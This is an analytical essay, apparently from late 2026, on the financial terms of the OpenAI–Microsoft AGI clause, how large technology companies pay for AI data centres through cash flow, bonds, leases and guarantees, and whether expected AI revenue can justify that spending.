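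The new terms therefore cost OpenAI $38 billion if AGI comes early and save it $50 billion if AGI comes late. With these numbers, OpenAI breaks even if AGI comes around the end of January 2030. Microsoft's position is roughly the reverse, but its 27% stake in OpenAI softens the effect, because it would bear about a quarter of any extra money OpenAI paid out, including payments to Microsoft itself.

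The table leaves out Microsoft's payments to OpenAI. If Microsoft sold $10 billion of OpenAI's models through Azure in 2027, it would owe OpenAI $2 billion under the 2025 terms and nothing under the 2026 terms.

### What the companies' choices reveal about their beliefs

OpenAI gave up the clause for the right to sell on Amazon's cloud, but that doesn't show that AGI was never a serious aim. The clause was a payment rule, and OpenAI can pursue AGI just as hard without it, just as a drug company that accepts a fixed fee in place of a bonus on approval still wants its drug approved. The newsletter Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning* comes close to the opposite conclusion when it calls access to Amazon's cloud "clearly worth more than whatever AGI meant".

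The contracts are much better evidence about another of OpenAI's early aims, which was to keep AGI from any investor. The 2019 clause did that, at least on paper. In October 2025 OpenAI promised Microsoft its post-AGI models through 2032, in a deal that also secured Microsoft's support for the reorganisation. OpenAI had once insisted on withholding AGI, so this binding concession is better evidence of the company's priorities than its mission statement is.

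Another reading is that both companies wanted certainty because they thought AGI was close. Altman encouraged this view early in 2026, when he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", so OpenAI was no longer making deals that stopped when it arrived, according to Reuters. But Microsoft could want certainty without expecting AGI soon. In the example above, even a 10% chance of verification at the start of 2028 would cost it $3.8 billion on average. Microsoft also reportedly worried about a premature declaration, which has more to do with OpenAI's board than with the technology.

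The payment terms would make more sense if the two chief executives believed the opposite of what they have said in public. OpenAI accepted terms that benefit it if AGI comes late, or if a panel would have been slow to recognise it, while Microsoft accepted terms that benefit it if AGI comes early. I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the payments were only part of the deal and the cap is secret. If the cap were $20 billion, OpenAI would lose only $8 billion from the change even if AGI were verified at the start of 2028, and it might accept that loss to reach Amazon's customers.

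Microsoft had other reasons to loosen the partnership. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) quotes the analyst David Berry, who thinks the company was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working more with Anthropic, which he called arguably the industry leader.

The contracts don't show how close OpenAI was to AGI, because the companies removed the clause before any panel had ruled on a claim. AGI may also be a condition in another of OpenAI's deals. According to Reuters, The Information reported that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. If so, Amazon and OpenAI could avoid the problem Microsoft had, since a stock-market listing would meet the condition without anyone having to define AGI.

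## How the data centres are being paid for

Amazon can promise OpenAI tens of billions of dollars because its shops, advertising and cloud business bring in so much cash. They brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September 2026 (Amazon, 2026), but the company spent more than that on buildings and equipment, leaving it $42.4 billion short. Most large technology companies are now in a similar position. Their existing businesses still pay for most of the data centres, and they borrow or sell shares to cover the rest. The term "debt-financed" fits Oracle, partly fits Amazon and Alphabet, and mostly doesn't fit Microsoft.

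### How much of the spending is borrowed

The five hyperscalers had capital expenditure of $416 billion in 2025, according to Vanguard figures in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*. Their latest plans for 2026 add up to about $820 billion, close to the $800 billion that Goldman Sachs estimated in September. For 2027, analysts' average forecast was $1.08 trillion in July, and some forecasts now reach $1.2 trillion. Most of this spending is on AI, but Amazon's total, for example, also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*).

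One measure of the borrowing is how much of this spending the companies could not have paid for with cash from their businesses.

| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Shortfall, as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | 20% |
| Alphabet | July to September 2026 | $42.3 billion | $51.4 billion | 18% |
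| Meta | July to September 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | 6% |
| Microsoft | July to September 2026 | $58.0 billion | $39.4 billion | None |
| Oracle | June to August 2026 | $23.1 billion | $28.5 billion | 19% |

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together spent about $207 billion in a quarter, if Amazon's latest three months are estimated as a quarter of its annual figures. Four of the five had a combined shortfall of $27 billion, or 13% of that total. Alphabet's figures come from Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*; Meta's from Meta (2026); Oracle's from CNA's *Oracle tops estimates as AI demand tempers cash-burn fears*; and Microsoft's from Freedom Bunker's *MSFT Rises On Azure Beat… But Bookings Shrink And Backlog Stalls* (2026).

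The other way is to count the bonds they sold. *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026) gives totals for 2026 up to late November, including bonds in foreign currencies.

| Company | Planned spending, 2026 | Bonds sold in 2026 | Bonds as a share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $99 billion | 45% |
| Alphabet | $195 billion to $205 billion | $80 billion | 40% |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion | $25 billion | 18% |
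| Microsoft | about $170 billion | None | 0% |
| Oracle | $90 billion to $95 billion, in the year to May 2027 | $25 billion | 27% |
| All five | about $820 billion | $229 billion | 28% |

Brill's figure for Oracle may leave out a $10 billion sale in November. If so, including it would raise Oracle's share to 38% and the total to 29%.

The second measure is higher because companies borrow not just to fill this year's gap but also to replace old bonds, build up cash for next year and buy stakes in other companies. Alphabet raised $41.1 billion from notes and new shares between July and September, more than four times its shortfall for the quarter. Probably between 13% and 28% of the five companies' spending therefore depends on ordinary debt, before counting the leases and guarantees described below.

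Borrowing has grown enormously, but so has spending, and the share of the five companies' spending covered by bonds has not clearly risen. Vanguard counted $93.3 billion of their bonds in 2025, or 22% of their spending that year. Gerut (2026), in *Google, Meta and the AI ‘hyperscalers’ are on a $1 trillion borrowing*, put the 2025 figure at $121 billion, or 29%. Vanguard probably left out bonds in foreign currencies, and without those the 2026 share would be 19%.

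Oracle has relied on outside money the most. It spent $55.7 billion on data centres in the year to May 2026, according to *Oracle spent $55.7B on data centres, plans to raise $40B more* (Stan, 2026). Its operating cash for the year fell $23.7 billion short of that, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Forecasts $30B Cash Flow By FY29, Helping Calm AI Capex Concerns*, so more than 40% of the money had to come from other sources.

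Microsoft's surplus was partly due to timing. The company had expected to spend $50 billion in the quarter, including leases, but spent $45.2 billion because some suppliers delivered late, according to CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears*. If it had spent the other $4.8 billion in cash, it would still have had nearly $14 billion left. It also took on about $5.8 billion of finance leases, which work much like loans.

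Larger totals in the news often cover many more borrowers. Mint (2026) reported in August that companies had raised $456 billion for AI from public markets that year, including $309 billion in investment-grade debt. Those figures came from Bank of America and covered all AI-related fundraising in those markets, including billions borrowed by Nvidia. Vanguard's count for the five hyperscalers alone was $132 billion up to the end of July. Dividing the $309 billion by the five companies' spending therefore makes them look far more indebted than they are.

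### Bonds in the company's own name

With an ordinary bond, the whole company owes the money. If Alphabet borrows to build a data centre that nobody uses, it must still repay its lenders from the profits of Google's search engine. Its shareholders would bear the loss long before the lenders did.

In February 2026 Alphabet sold a bond that it does not have to repay for 100 years, the first from a technology company in decades. At an interest rate of 6%, $1,000 paid in a century is worth about $3 today, so a buyer is paying almost entirely for the interest. Life insurers and corporate pension funds are the usual buyers of very long bonds, because they owe money to their own customers for decades. AI chips may last only five years, so the buyer is betting that Alphabet will have some profitable business in the 2080s, which hardly requires an opinion about AGI.

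These companies' share of new investment-grade bonds in the United States rose from 2% in 2024 to 11% in the first seven months of 2026, according to Vanguard. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, Gerut found, though the company ended the year with $126.8 billion in cash.

### Separate entities and lease-backed notes

Meta has also kept some borrowing off its balance sheet, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Big Tech piles on $350 billion in debt*. The best-known arrangement is for Hyperion, a very large data centre in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to own the site, with the funds holding 80% and Meta 20%. A separate entity on Blue Owl's side sold about $27 billion of bonds to pay for it. Meta will rent the whole site for four years at first, with options to renew.

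The short lease lets Meta leave most of the future rent out of its reported debt. Gerut explains, citing the rating agency Moody's, that US rules require a company to count renewal periods as a liability only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew.

Lenders would not normally finance a building for decades based on a four-year lease, so Meta also guaranteed the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. Suppose the guaranteed value after eight years is $20 billion. If Meta leaves then and the owners can get only $12 billion for the site, Meta pays them the $8 billion difference, up to a cap. This gives bondholders much of the protection they would have had if Meta had borrowed the money itself, so a careful reader of Meta's accounts would treat at least part of the $27 billion as Meta's debt.

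Other data centres use a simpler arrangement, in which a property company builds the site and sells notes that it will repay from the rent. Investors judge the notes mainly by who the tenant is. Leases that the tenant has signed but that have not yet started don't appear as debt in its accounts. Moody's found in February that the five hyperscalers had $662 billion of these leases, out of total commitments of $969 billion. Oracle alone had more than $248 billion, about twice what it had borrowed directly.

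Anders Persson, who runs bond investments at the fund manager Nuveen, told Gerut that his firm effectively has to view such leases as debt. That is sensible for judging whether a company can pay its bills, but the leases don't belong in a calculation of how much of this year's construction the company paid for with borrowed money. Other firms are putting up the leased buildings, the company will pay the rent over many years, and part of that rent covers services it has not yet received.

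### Guarantees

*Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet has promised to pay up to $98.5 billion if other companies fail to meet their obligations on data centres and power equipment. A small cloud company may be unable to rent a large data centre because the landlord's lenders don't trust it to keep paying rent for ten years. If Google guarantees the payments, the lenders can rely on Google's credit instead. Google did this in 2025 for Fluidstack, a young cloud company renting from the data-centre owner TeraWulf.

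Alphabet has to pay on such a guarantee only if the tenant fails, which is most likely when demand for AI computing is weak and Alphabet's own data centres are also short of customers. Adding the whole $98.5 billion to Alphabet's debts would overstate what it is likely to owe, since the tenants won't all fail and someone else might rent the buildings, but leaving it out would mean assuming that no tenant will fail.

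Besides the guarantees, Alphabet has $924.4 billion of commitments to buy things such as chips, servers, electricity and video rights, and $130.5 billion of leases that have not started. These are mostly promises of future spending, and much of the money will come from Alphabet's ordinary income.

### New shares and customers' money

Some of the money comes from selling new shares, which isn't debt because the company never has to repay the buyers. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentioned in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Between July and September, Alphabet raised $12.4 billion by selling new shares gradually at the market price. It bought back no shares that quarter, though it had been buying them back a year earlier.

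Meta is preparing to do something similar. In January 2027 it will create a class of non-voting shares, partly to raise money for AI. Investors who buy them will share in any losses but have no say in the spending, and Zuckerberg will keep control.

Oracle has sold $20 billion of new shares since June and planned to sell $10 billion more. Some customers also pay in advance, and these prepayments covered $11.36 billion of the $28.5 billion Oracle spent between June and August. Its shortfall for that period was $5.4 billion. Prepayments usually count as cash from operations, so without them the shortfall would have been closer to $17 billion, unless Oracle had also bought fewer chips.

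In October Oracle pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of extra capital through its 2030 financial year. The pledge excludes the refinancing of old debt, and Oracle said it would also rely on customers' prepayments, hardware that customers supply themselves, and "vendor financing", which lets it pay suppliers later (Oracle, 2026). Oracle could therefore keep the pledge and still owe its suppliers much more than it does today.

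### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to pay

Asianet Newsable reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had reached $900.9 billion by the time the company went public. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon come to about $688 billion at face value.

Anthropic can easily afford the first year's payments. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, and the company raised $107.3 billion in November. Paying the other $830 billion depends much more on growth. Spread evenly over nine years, it would come to about $92 billion a year, excluding staff costs. That is well above Anthropic's present revenue, which was $17 billion in the third quarter, or $68 billion a year.

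These commitments are purchase contracts, not loans. When Anthropic promises to pay Amazon for computers, Amazon records the contract as future revenue and then builds data centres to fulfil it. Adding the commitments to the hyperscalers' spending would therefore count the same transaction twice.

Signed orders still help cloud companies borrow large amounts. Oracle had $664 billion of contracted future revenue at the end of August, and CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive* describes Oracle as relying heavily on OpenAI, which is losing money. Oracle had $125.3 billion of borrowings and $36.4 billion in cash.

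### From OpenAI's promise to a bondholder

Oracle rents many of the buildings in which it runs computers for customers such as OpenAI. This chain of landlord, cloud company and AI developer is typical.

A property company spends $4 billion on a building with power and cooling. It puts in $0.8 billion of its own money and raises $3.2 billion by selling 15-year notes at 7% interest. Oracle signs a 15-year lease at $400 million a year, which covers the $351 million a year needed to repay the notes with interest. Oracle then borrows $6 billion at 6% and fills the building with chips. OpenAI agrees to pay Oracle $2.8 billion a year for five years.

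As long as OpenAI pays in full, everyone involved does well. Each year Oracle pays $0.4 billion in rent, $0.5 billion for electricity and staff, and $0.36 billion in interest, which leaves $1.54 billion. After five years it has $7.7 billion, enough to repay the $6 billion and keep $1.7 billion.

If OpenAI's revenue falls short of expectations and it pays only half, Oracle is left with $0.14 billion a year, or $0.7 billion after five years, and must find the other $5.3 billion from its older software business or a new customer. Oracle's shareholders lose money, but the property company and the noteholders still receive their rent and may not know that OpenAI has paid less.

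The noteholders are at risk only if Oracle also stops paying, in which case they can take the building. If that happens early on and the building sells for only $2.4 billion, they get back 75 cents of each dollar they lent, and the property company loses its entire $0.8 billion. If Google or another financially strong company had guaranteed the rent, its shareholders would bear much of this loss instead.

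Oracle faces a problem even if OpenAI honours its contract. The $300 billion contract reportedly lasts about five years, while Oracle has disclosed that most of its new data-centre leases run for 15 to 19. When the contract ends, the chips will be old and Oracle will still owe ten years of rent, or $4 billion. It will need OpenAI to renew or another customer to take the building, and a data centre designed for today's chips may need expensive changes by then.

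An industry-wide shortfall would hit shareholders first and hardest, since they own what is left after everyone else has been paid. Next would come lenders to smaller companies, which include insurers and pension funds, so some people who have never bought an AI company's shares would eventually lose money too. Many of the borrowers in earlier building booms failed. Gerut recalls that WorldCom and Global Crossing collapsed after laying too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s, and that roughly half of 3,000 small American electricity companies disappeared or were sold in the early twentieth century. Other companies then got the cables and power lines cheaply.

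### What lenders charge

Lenders have asked for more interest as the borrowing has grown. In August the hyperscalers' bonds due in 2035 yielded 5.7% on average, 1.05 percentage points more than US government bonds, according to Mint. A year earlier the yield was 4.75% and the gap was 0.44 points. Much of the increase in the gap probably reflects the number of bonds for sale as well as the risk of default, because investors want a higher yield before they lend even more to the same few companies.

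The price of default insurance isolates the risk of default a little better. The buyer of a credit default swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. In August, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt for five years cost $213,000 a year, up from $43,000 a year earlier. For Alphabet, the cost rose from $33,000 to $56,000.

If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, Oracle's fee implies roughly a 16% chance of default within five years, and Alphabet's implies a little under 5%. Both figures overstate the chance of default because the sellers also charge for bearing the risk, so the gap between the two companies is more informative. Insurance against a Microsoft default is the cheapest among the largest technology companies, CNA reported, which fits Microsoft's stronger cash flow.

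In July 2026 the rating agency S&P cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB-, one step above "junk", or debt below investment grade. The Daily Upside's *Oracle Raises Another $20 Billion in Debt and Equity* reports that Oracle sold $10 billion of bonds in November. Investors were worried enough to demand up to 3.35 percentage points more interest than the US government pays, about what a junk-rated company might pay. But they placed orders for as much as $38 billion, nearly four times what Oracle was selling.

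Lenders have become pickier about other companies too. Amazon got an unusually cool response to a $25 billion bond sale in July. S&P thinks Meta has fewer ways than its peers to make money from AI, so in October it put Meta's AA- rating on negative outlook, which means it may cut the rating. Brill reports that investors now want faster repayment, stronger leases and completed buildings instead of construction sites.

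On 19 October Mark Habib, who oversees digital infrastructure at S&P, warned that the largest hyperscalers may carry more AI-related exposure than public information shows. According to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026), he described companies that effectively guarantee a large project or support a smaller AI firm. Some of these commitments may not appear in the companies' disclosures or in the deals S&P rates. He had no estimate of how large these commitments are.

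Nine days later Alphabet reported its $98.5 billion of guarantees. The figure shows how large such promises can be at one company, though it is not hidden debt, because it is now public. Habib also said S&P saw no need to change its ratings then. His warning was about uncertainty in the figures, and people who quote it as evidence of an approaching default are going further than he did.

### Why most of the five can carry the debt

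Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion between July and September, 30% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's net profit rose 32% to $36.6 billion, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). Amazon had its highest operating margin ever. Meta's operating profit fell because of a large legal charge, but it still held $82.5 billion in cash and investments that it could sell quickly. All four have high credit ratings. Together with Oracle, they paid a little over $10 billion in interest in 2025, which is small compared with their profits. By contrast, many of the companies that borrowed during the dot-com boom had no free cash flow, and some had no revenue.

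Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson, told Bloomberg that the five companies' combined debt "doesn't look bad" and would worry him if it were ten times larger. Brill makes a similar case by comparing growth in debt with growth in earnings. The hyperscalers' debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation have risen by $323 billion. Brill manages bond funds at Invesco, which may own some of this debt, so he has an interest in other investors staying calm. His earnings measure also leaves out depreciation, the yearly charge for wear on buildings and equipment, which is one of the largest costs of running a data centre.

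Ordinary profits also make the companies look financially stronger than they are. Alphabet deducted only $8.4 billion of depreciation from its third-quarter profit, so most of the $51.4 billion it spent on property and equipment will reduce later profits.

Even so, the forecasts suggest strain at the strongest companies, with little sign of insolvency. Brill expects the hyperscalers' combined free cash flow to fall to about minus $200 billion in 2027, when they would need outside money for 17% to 19% of their $1.08 trillion to $1.2 trillion in spending. Brill expects their cash flow to become positive again by 2029. S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX each to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects her company's free cash flow to stay positive. S&P and Hood may disagree partly because they treat leases differently.

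## Whether the companies' reasons justify the spending

Executives have given investors four main reasons to expect a profit from data centres: customers want more computing power than they can get, building too little is riskier than building too much, spare computers will have other uses, and AGI or superintelligence will repay the whole investment. They regularly give the first three on earnings calls. They have given the fourth on calls too, but they have made its boldest versions in interviews and speeches.

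### Demand and signed contracts

Andy Jassy wrote to Amazon's shareholders in April 2026 that the company was not spending about $200 billion that year "on a hunch". Customers, including OpenAI, had already committed to use a substantial portion of what Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, was building. Two large customers had asked to buy all of Amazon's 2026 capacity on Graviton, a general-purpose processor, so the shortage went beyond specialised AI chips. Fortune (2026) reported that Jassy raised the spending figure to $220 billion on the July earnings call and said Amazon still wouldn't meet demand. He blamed the increase on the price of memory chips, so the extra $20 billion probably bought little extra capacity.

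Mark Zuckerberg made the same case on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), saying there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand". He said other companies had offered to rent Meta's computers for well above what Meta had paid for them. Such offers are better evidence of a shortage than an executive's impression of demand, but Zuckerberg named no bidder and no price.

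Signed contracts are better still, provided the customer can pay. AWS had $496 billion of unfilled orders in mid-2026, according to StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Together, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised Amazon about $248 billion. If the $496 billion includes both promises in full, these two customers account for half of it. One of them, OpenAI, is losing a great deal of money.

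### Underinvesting and other uses

Sundar Pichai gave the best-known version of the second reason on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). Fierce Network quotes him as saying that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting, since Alphabet could use spare infrastructure elsewhere. In October 2025 Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta wanted to be sure it was "not underinvesting", according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). A month earlier, he said in a podcast interview that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was the bigger risk.

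Whether this argument works depends on how much a company would lose on capacity it didn't need. Suppose Alphabet is considering spending an extra $100 billion on data centres. If the demand arrives, Alphabet makes a profit of $60 billion over their lifetime. If it doesn't, Search and YouTube can use enough of the computers that Alphabet loses only $40 billion. Building makes sense if the chance of the demand arriving is above 40%.

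But a slump in demand for AI would probably hit every company at once, and all of them would be trying to rent out spare computers. If Alphabet lost $80 billion in that case, the spending would be justified only if the chance of demand arriving were above 57%. Alphabet's spending has also grown since Pichai spoke, from an expected $12 billion or more a quarter to $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Search might easily absorb a few billion dollars' worth of unwanted chips but be unable to absorb $50 billion worth.

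Many shareholders seem to share both of Pichai's worries. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes investors as worried about overspending and about companies falling behind by spending too little.

Zuckerberg set out a fallback plan on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said Meta would build computing capacity early in case superintelligence arrived within a few years. If it took longer, the company would use the computers to improve its advertising and recommendations, and it could rent out any that were left. In the worst case, Meta would slow construction for a while and accept "some loss and depreciation" until it needed all the capacity it had.

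Meta's results since then give the plan modest support. Revenue grew 26% in the third quarters of both 2025 and 2026, while quarterly capital expenditure rose from $19.4 billion to $34.9 billion. Keeping up that rate on a larger base is impressive, and AI probably helped. But operating profit rose only 11%, even without the 2026 legal charge, because costs grew faster than sales.

Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, described a cheaper safeguard on the July 2026 call. For 2028 and later, Meta is preparing buildings and network connections now but waiting to decide on servers until it knows how many it needs. If a finished site would cost $10 billion, including $7 billion for chips, Meta could stop after spending $3 billion.

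### AGI as the thing that pays

On the October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence came early, Meta would be "ideally positioned for a generational paradigm shift", but he didn't estimate what that would earn. On Alphabet's July 2026 call, managers said that the company's own AI chips went first to developing frontier AGI, then to Search, YouTube and cloud customers, according to StatementDog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). They also said they were increasingly optimistic about returns, but they were talking about AI products in general. Eddie Wu of Alibaba went further, telling analysts how much of the world economy AGI might affect, but he was describing a market rather than forecasting Alibaba's income.

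Sam Altman made the argument most bluntly in an onstage interview in San Francisco in May 2019. He said that OpenAI had no idea how it would make money, and that it had told its investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. OpenAI has since begun earning money from subscriptions and business customers. Nobody can check Altman's 2019 answer with arithmetic, but the other three reasons imply that data centres will earn enough from known kinds of customer, which can be tested.

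### The break-even sum

Goldman Sachs estimates that the five hyperscalers will spend $800 billion in 2026. Suppose 70% of that goes on chips that last five years and 30% on buildings that last twenty.

1. The chips cost $560 billion and lose $112 billion of value a year. The buildings cost $240 billion and lose $12 billion a year. Depreciation is therefore $124 billion a year.
2. Investors could have put their $800 billion somewhere else. A 10% return on it is $80 billion a year.
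3. The data centres must bring in $204 billion a year after paying for electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take 40 cents of each dollar of sales, which leaves a margin of 60% before capital costs, sales must reach $340 billion a year.

The answer changes a good deal with the life of the chips and the margin.

| Life of the chips | Sales needed at a 50% margin | At a 60% margin | At a 70% margin |
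|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $557 billion | $464 billion | $398 billion |
| 4 years | $464 billion | $387 billion | $331 billion |
| 5 years | $408 billion | $340 billion | $291 billion |
| 6 years | $371 billion | $309 billion | $265 billion |

Jassy's letter puts the useful life of chips and servers at five to six years, and that of data centres at more than thirty. *More Big Tech company debt ‘would increase the macro risks’* (Edwards, 2025) gives AI chips only a few years, because newer models make them obsolete. Both could be right, since an old chip can keep running while the rent it earns falls. If the rent drops by 25% a year, a chip that runs for five years earns about as much as one that runs for three years at a constant rent. Amazon's newest AI chip already does 30% to 40% more for the money than the one before it. The offers to Meta suggest, though, that the shortage is holding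 rents up for now.

The 60% margin is an assumption, but present results make it look reasonable. AWS kept 39 cents of each dollar of sales between July and September after all its costs, including depreciation, according to Amazon. Google Cloud kept 36 cents, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). The company in the example needs to keep only 24 cents. But both businesses include older services unrelated to AI, and neither has yet recorded the full depreciation on this year's chips. Jassy told analysts in October that margins had long been strong on Amazon's core cloud services and were "rapidly improving" on AI, according to AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon’s Income* (2026), which suggests that AI is not yet as profitable.

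The $340 billion estimate is slightly too high in one respect, because it applies a 10% return to the full $800 billion every year, even after the companies have earned part of the money back. Treating the cost like a mortgage, with equal payments over the life of each asset, lowers the required sales to about $293 billion. But Jassy wrote that Amazon pays for equipment 6 to 24 months before it can bill customers. A one-year delay raises the figure to about $322 billion, so the original estimate is close enough.

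But that calculation covers only one year's construction. By the same method, the $416 billion that the companies spent in 2025 requires sales of about $177 billion a year, and the $1.08 trillion forecast for 2027 requires $459 billion a year. Once all three years' data centres are running, near the end of the decade, the total required will be nearly $1 trillion a year.

S&P has projected that six of the largest spenders will spend more than $7 trillion from 2025 to 2030. With that total, depreciation would be $1.085 trillion a year, a 10% return would be $700 billion a year, and the companies would need just under $3 trillion a year in sales. This is an upper bound, because the chips bought in 2025 will have worn out by 2030 and the companies will have recovered part of the cost of later ones. If spending follows current forecasts to 2027 and then stays level, and the return is calculated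 only on the assets' remaining value, the sales needed in 2030 fall to about $2.4 trillion.

TheWrap's *Amazon Shares Sink Over 5% on Earnings Miss* reports that Jassy thinks AWS could reach $1 trillion in annual sales within five to ten years, which no business has ever done. AWS would have to grow by 40% a year to get there in five years, or by 18% a year to get there in ten. Even the lower figure for 2030 would require more than two businesses of that size.

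### What customers pay for AI now

Adding up the AI revenue that companies report would greatly overstate how much customers pay for AI. Suppose customers pay OpenAI $100, and OpenAI adds $50 from its investors and pays Oracle $150 for computers. The two companies together report $250 in sales, but OpenAI's customers have paid only $100. To avoid this, the table starts with the two big developers' sales, and its figures for the cloud companies warrant more caution.

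| Business | Sales, at an annual rate | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July to September 2026 | $68 billion | All of it |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | $50 billion | All of it |
| AWS, AI services only, July 2026 | More than $25 billion | Sales to customers other than AI developers |
| Google Cloud, increase over the year to September 2026 | $62 billion | AI sales to customers other than AI developers |

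The Paypers (2026) reported that OpenAI's figure comes from an investor source whom Reuters interviewed, and that OpenAI told investors to expect $70 billion by the end of the year. Mint's *Amazon's cloud business grows 39%, but $42 billion in cash flows out* (2026) gives the figure for AWS. Amazon also reported more than $25 billion a year from its chip business, but customers use those chips by renting AWS computers, so much of that money would overlap with the AI figure.

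OpenAI and Anthropic together make $118 billion a year. Adding the other two lines in full brings the total to $205 billion, but this counts some of the developers' money twice and treats all of Google Cloud's growth as coming from AI. Both totals leave out Microsoft's own AI products and any extra advertising Meta and Google sell because of AI. About $200 billion is therefore a fair guess for late 2026, though it could easily be off by $50 billion either way.

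That is well short of the $340 billion that this year's spending requires, but most of this year's data centres are not yet bringing in revenue. Today's customers mostly use computers bought in 2025 or earlier, and the 2025 spending requires $177 billion a year. So far, sales have roughly kept up. This comparison slightly overstates how well sales cover the spending on data centres, because OpenAI and Anthropic also have to pay their researchers out of their sales.

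Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times. Amazon projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its revenue from $184 billion a year to about $360 billion. By the break-even calculation, the extra $177 billion would pay for roughly $415 billion of construction. Amazon will spend $220 billion this year, including some on warehouses and satellites, and will probably spend at least as much in 2027. If Amazon's forecast is right, AWS can just about pay for two years of building without AGI.

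### Circular money

Jassy's forecast relies partly on customers that Amazon has helped fund. OpenAI and Anthropic have driven much of the recent growth at AWS, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* (2026). When a supplier funds its own customers, critics call it circular financing.

Amazon may invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion on Amazon's computers. Amazon's investment could therefore fund at most a little over a third of the order, leaving OpenAI to find at least $88 billion elsewhere. But OpenAI can also pay with money from its many other investors, and Amazon would record those payments as sales too.

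Whether a developer's customers cover its computing bill matters more. Anthropic's currently do. In the first half of 2026, it spent nearly $9 billion on computing and infrastructure, a little over half its revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. Even at its October rate, its sales would be $12.5 billion a quarter, less than that loss. Investors are paying a large part of OpenAI's costs, so if they stopped, it would have to cut its orders or raise its prices sharply.

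Anthropic could get into the same position. Its computing commitments rise steeply in later years, while many of its customers can cut their spending at any time. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

### Do the customers get their money's worth?

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, thinks demand will disappoint. In *Russell's Teapot*, a working paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, Storm (2026) gave four signs that the AI boom was near its peak: a shortage of cash at leading AI firms, a price war, trouble among private lenders, and higher energy costs and interest rates. Storm also noted that Nvidia gets more than half its revenue from three customers and supports other AI companies through circular deals.

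Storm's deeper argument is that checking AI tools' work for mistakes uses up much of the time they save. Suppose an AI drafts a contract that would have taken a lawyer three hours, but the lawyer needs two hours to check it. The law firm has saved only one hour, so it won't pay the AI company for three. Storm cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries, in which about 80% reported that AI had no measurable effect on their productivity or employment over the past three years.

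The point about checking is sound, and the need to check limits what AI companies can charge. But for most of those three years, firms were using much weaker models than they can buy today. Storm's claim that language models cannot reason is hard to reconcile with models that prove open theorems. He also wrote in April that AI firms were "light-years away" from making a profit, but Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of the year was $693 million, or about 4 cents per dollar of sales.

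In October Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Apollo helps to finance data centres, so Slok had no obvious reason to understate the demand for them. He may be right about profits but wrong about AI revenue. If a bank spends $50 million on Claude and saves $50 million, its profit doesn't change, but Anthropic has $50 million in revenue. A bank that cuts its costs may also have to pass the savings on to its customers because other banks have done the same.

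This can't go on indefinitely if customers gain nothing. The Los Angeles Times columnist who quoted Slok reported that some companies were already cutting back as prices rose. But Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much as a year earlier on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Many of those companies, though not all, are outside the technology industry. They may be spending partly in the hope of future gains, so a few more years of renewals would be much better evidence that they benefit than one year of growth.

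Jason Pompeii, a debt analyst at the rating agency Fitch, told Bloomberg that he didn't think anyone knew yet whether Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta would earn a return, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What falling costs do

Optimists reply that AI keeps getting cheaper to run. Lower costs help data centre owners only if customers then use AI much more. If the cost of answering a question falls to a tenth and competition pushes the price down by the same proportion, customers must ask ten times as many questions for revenue to stay the same.

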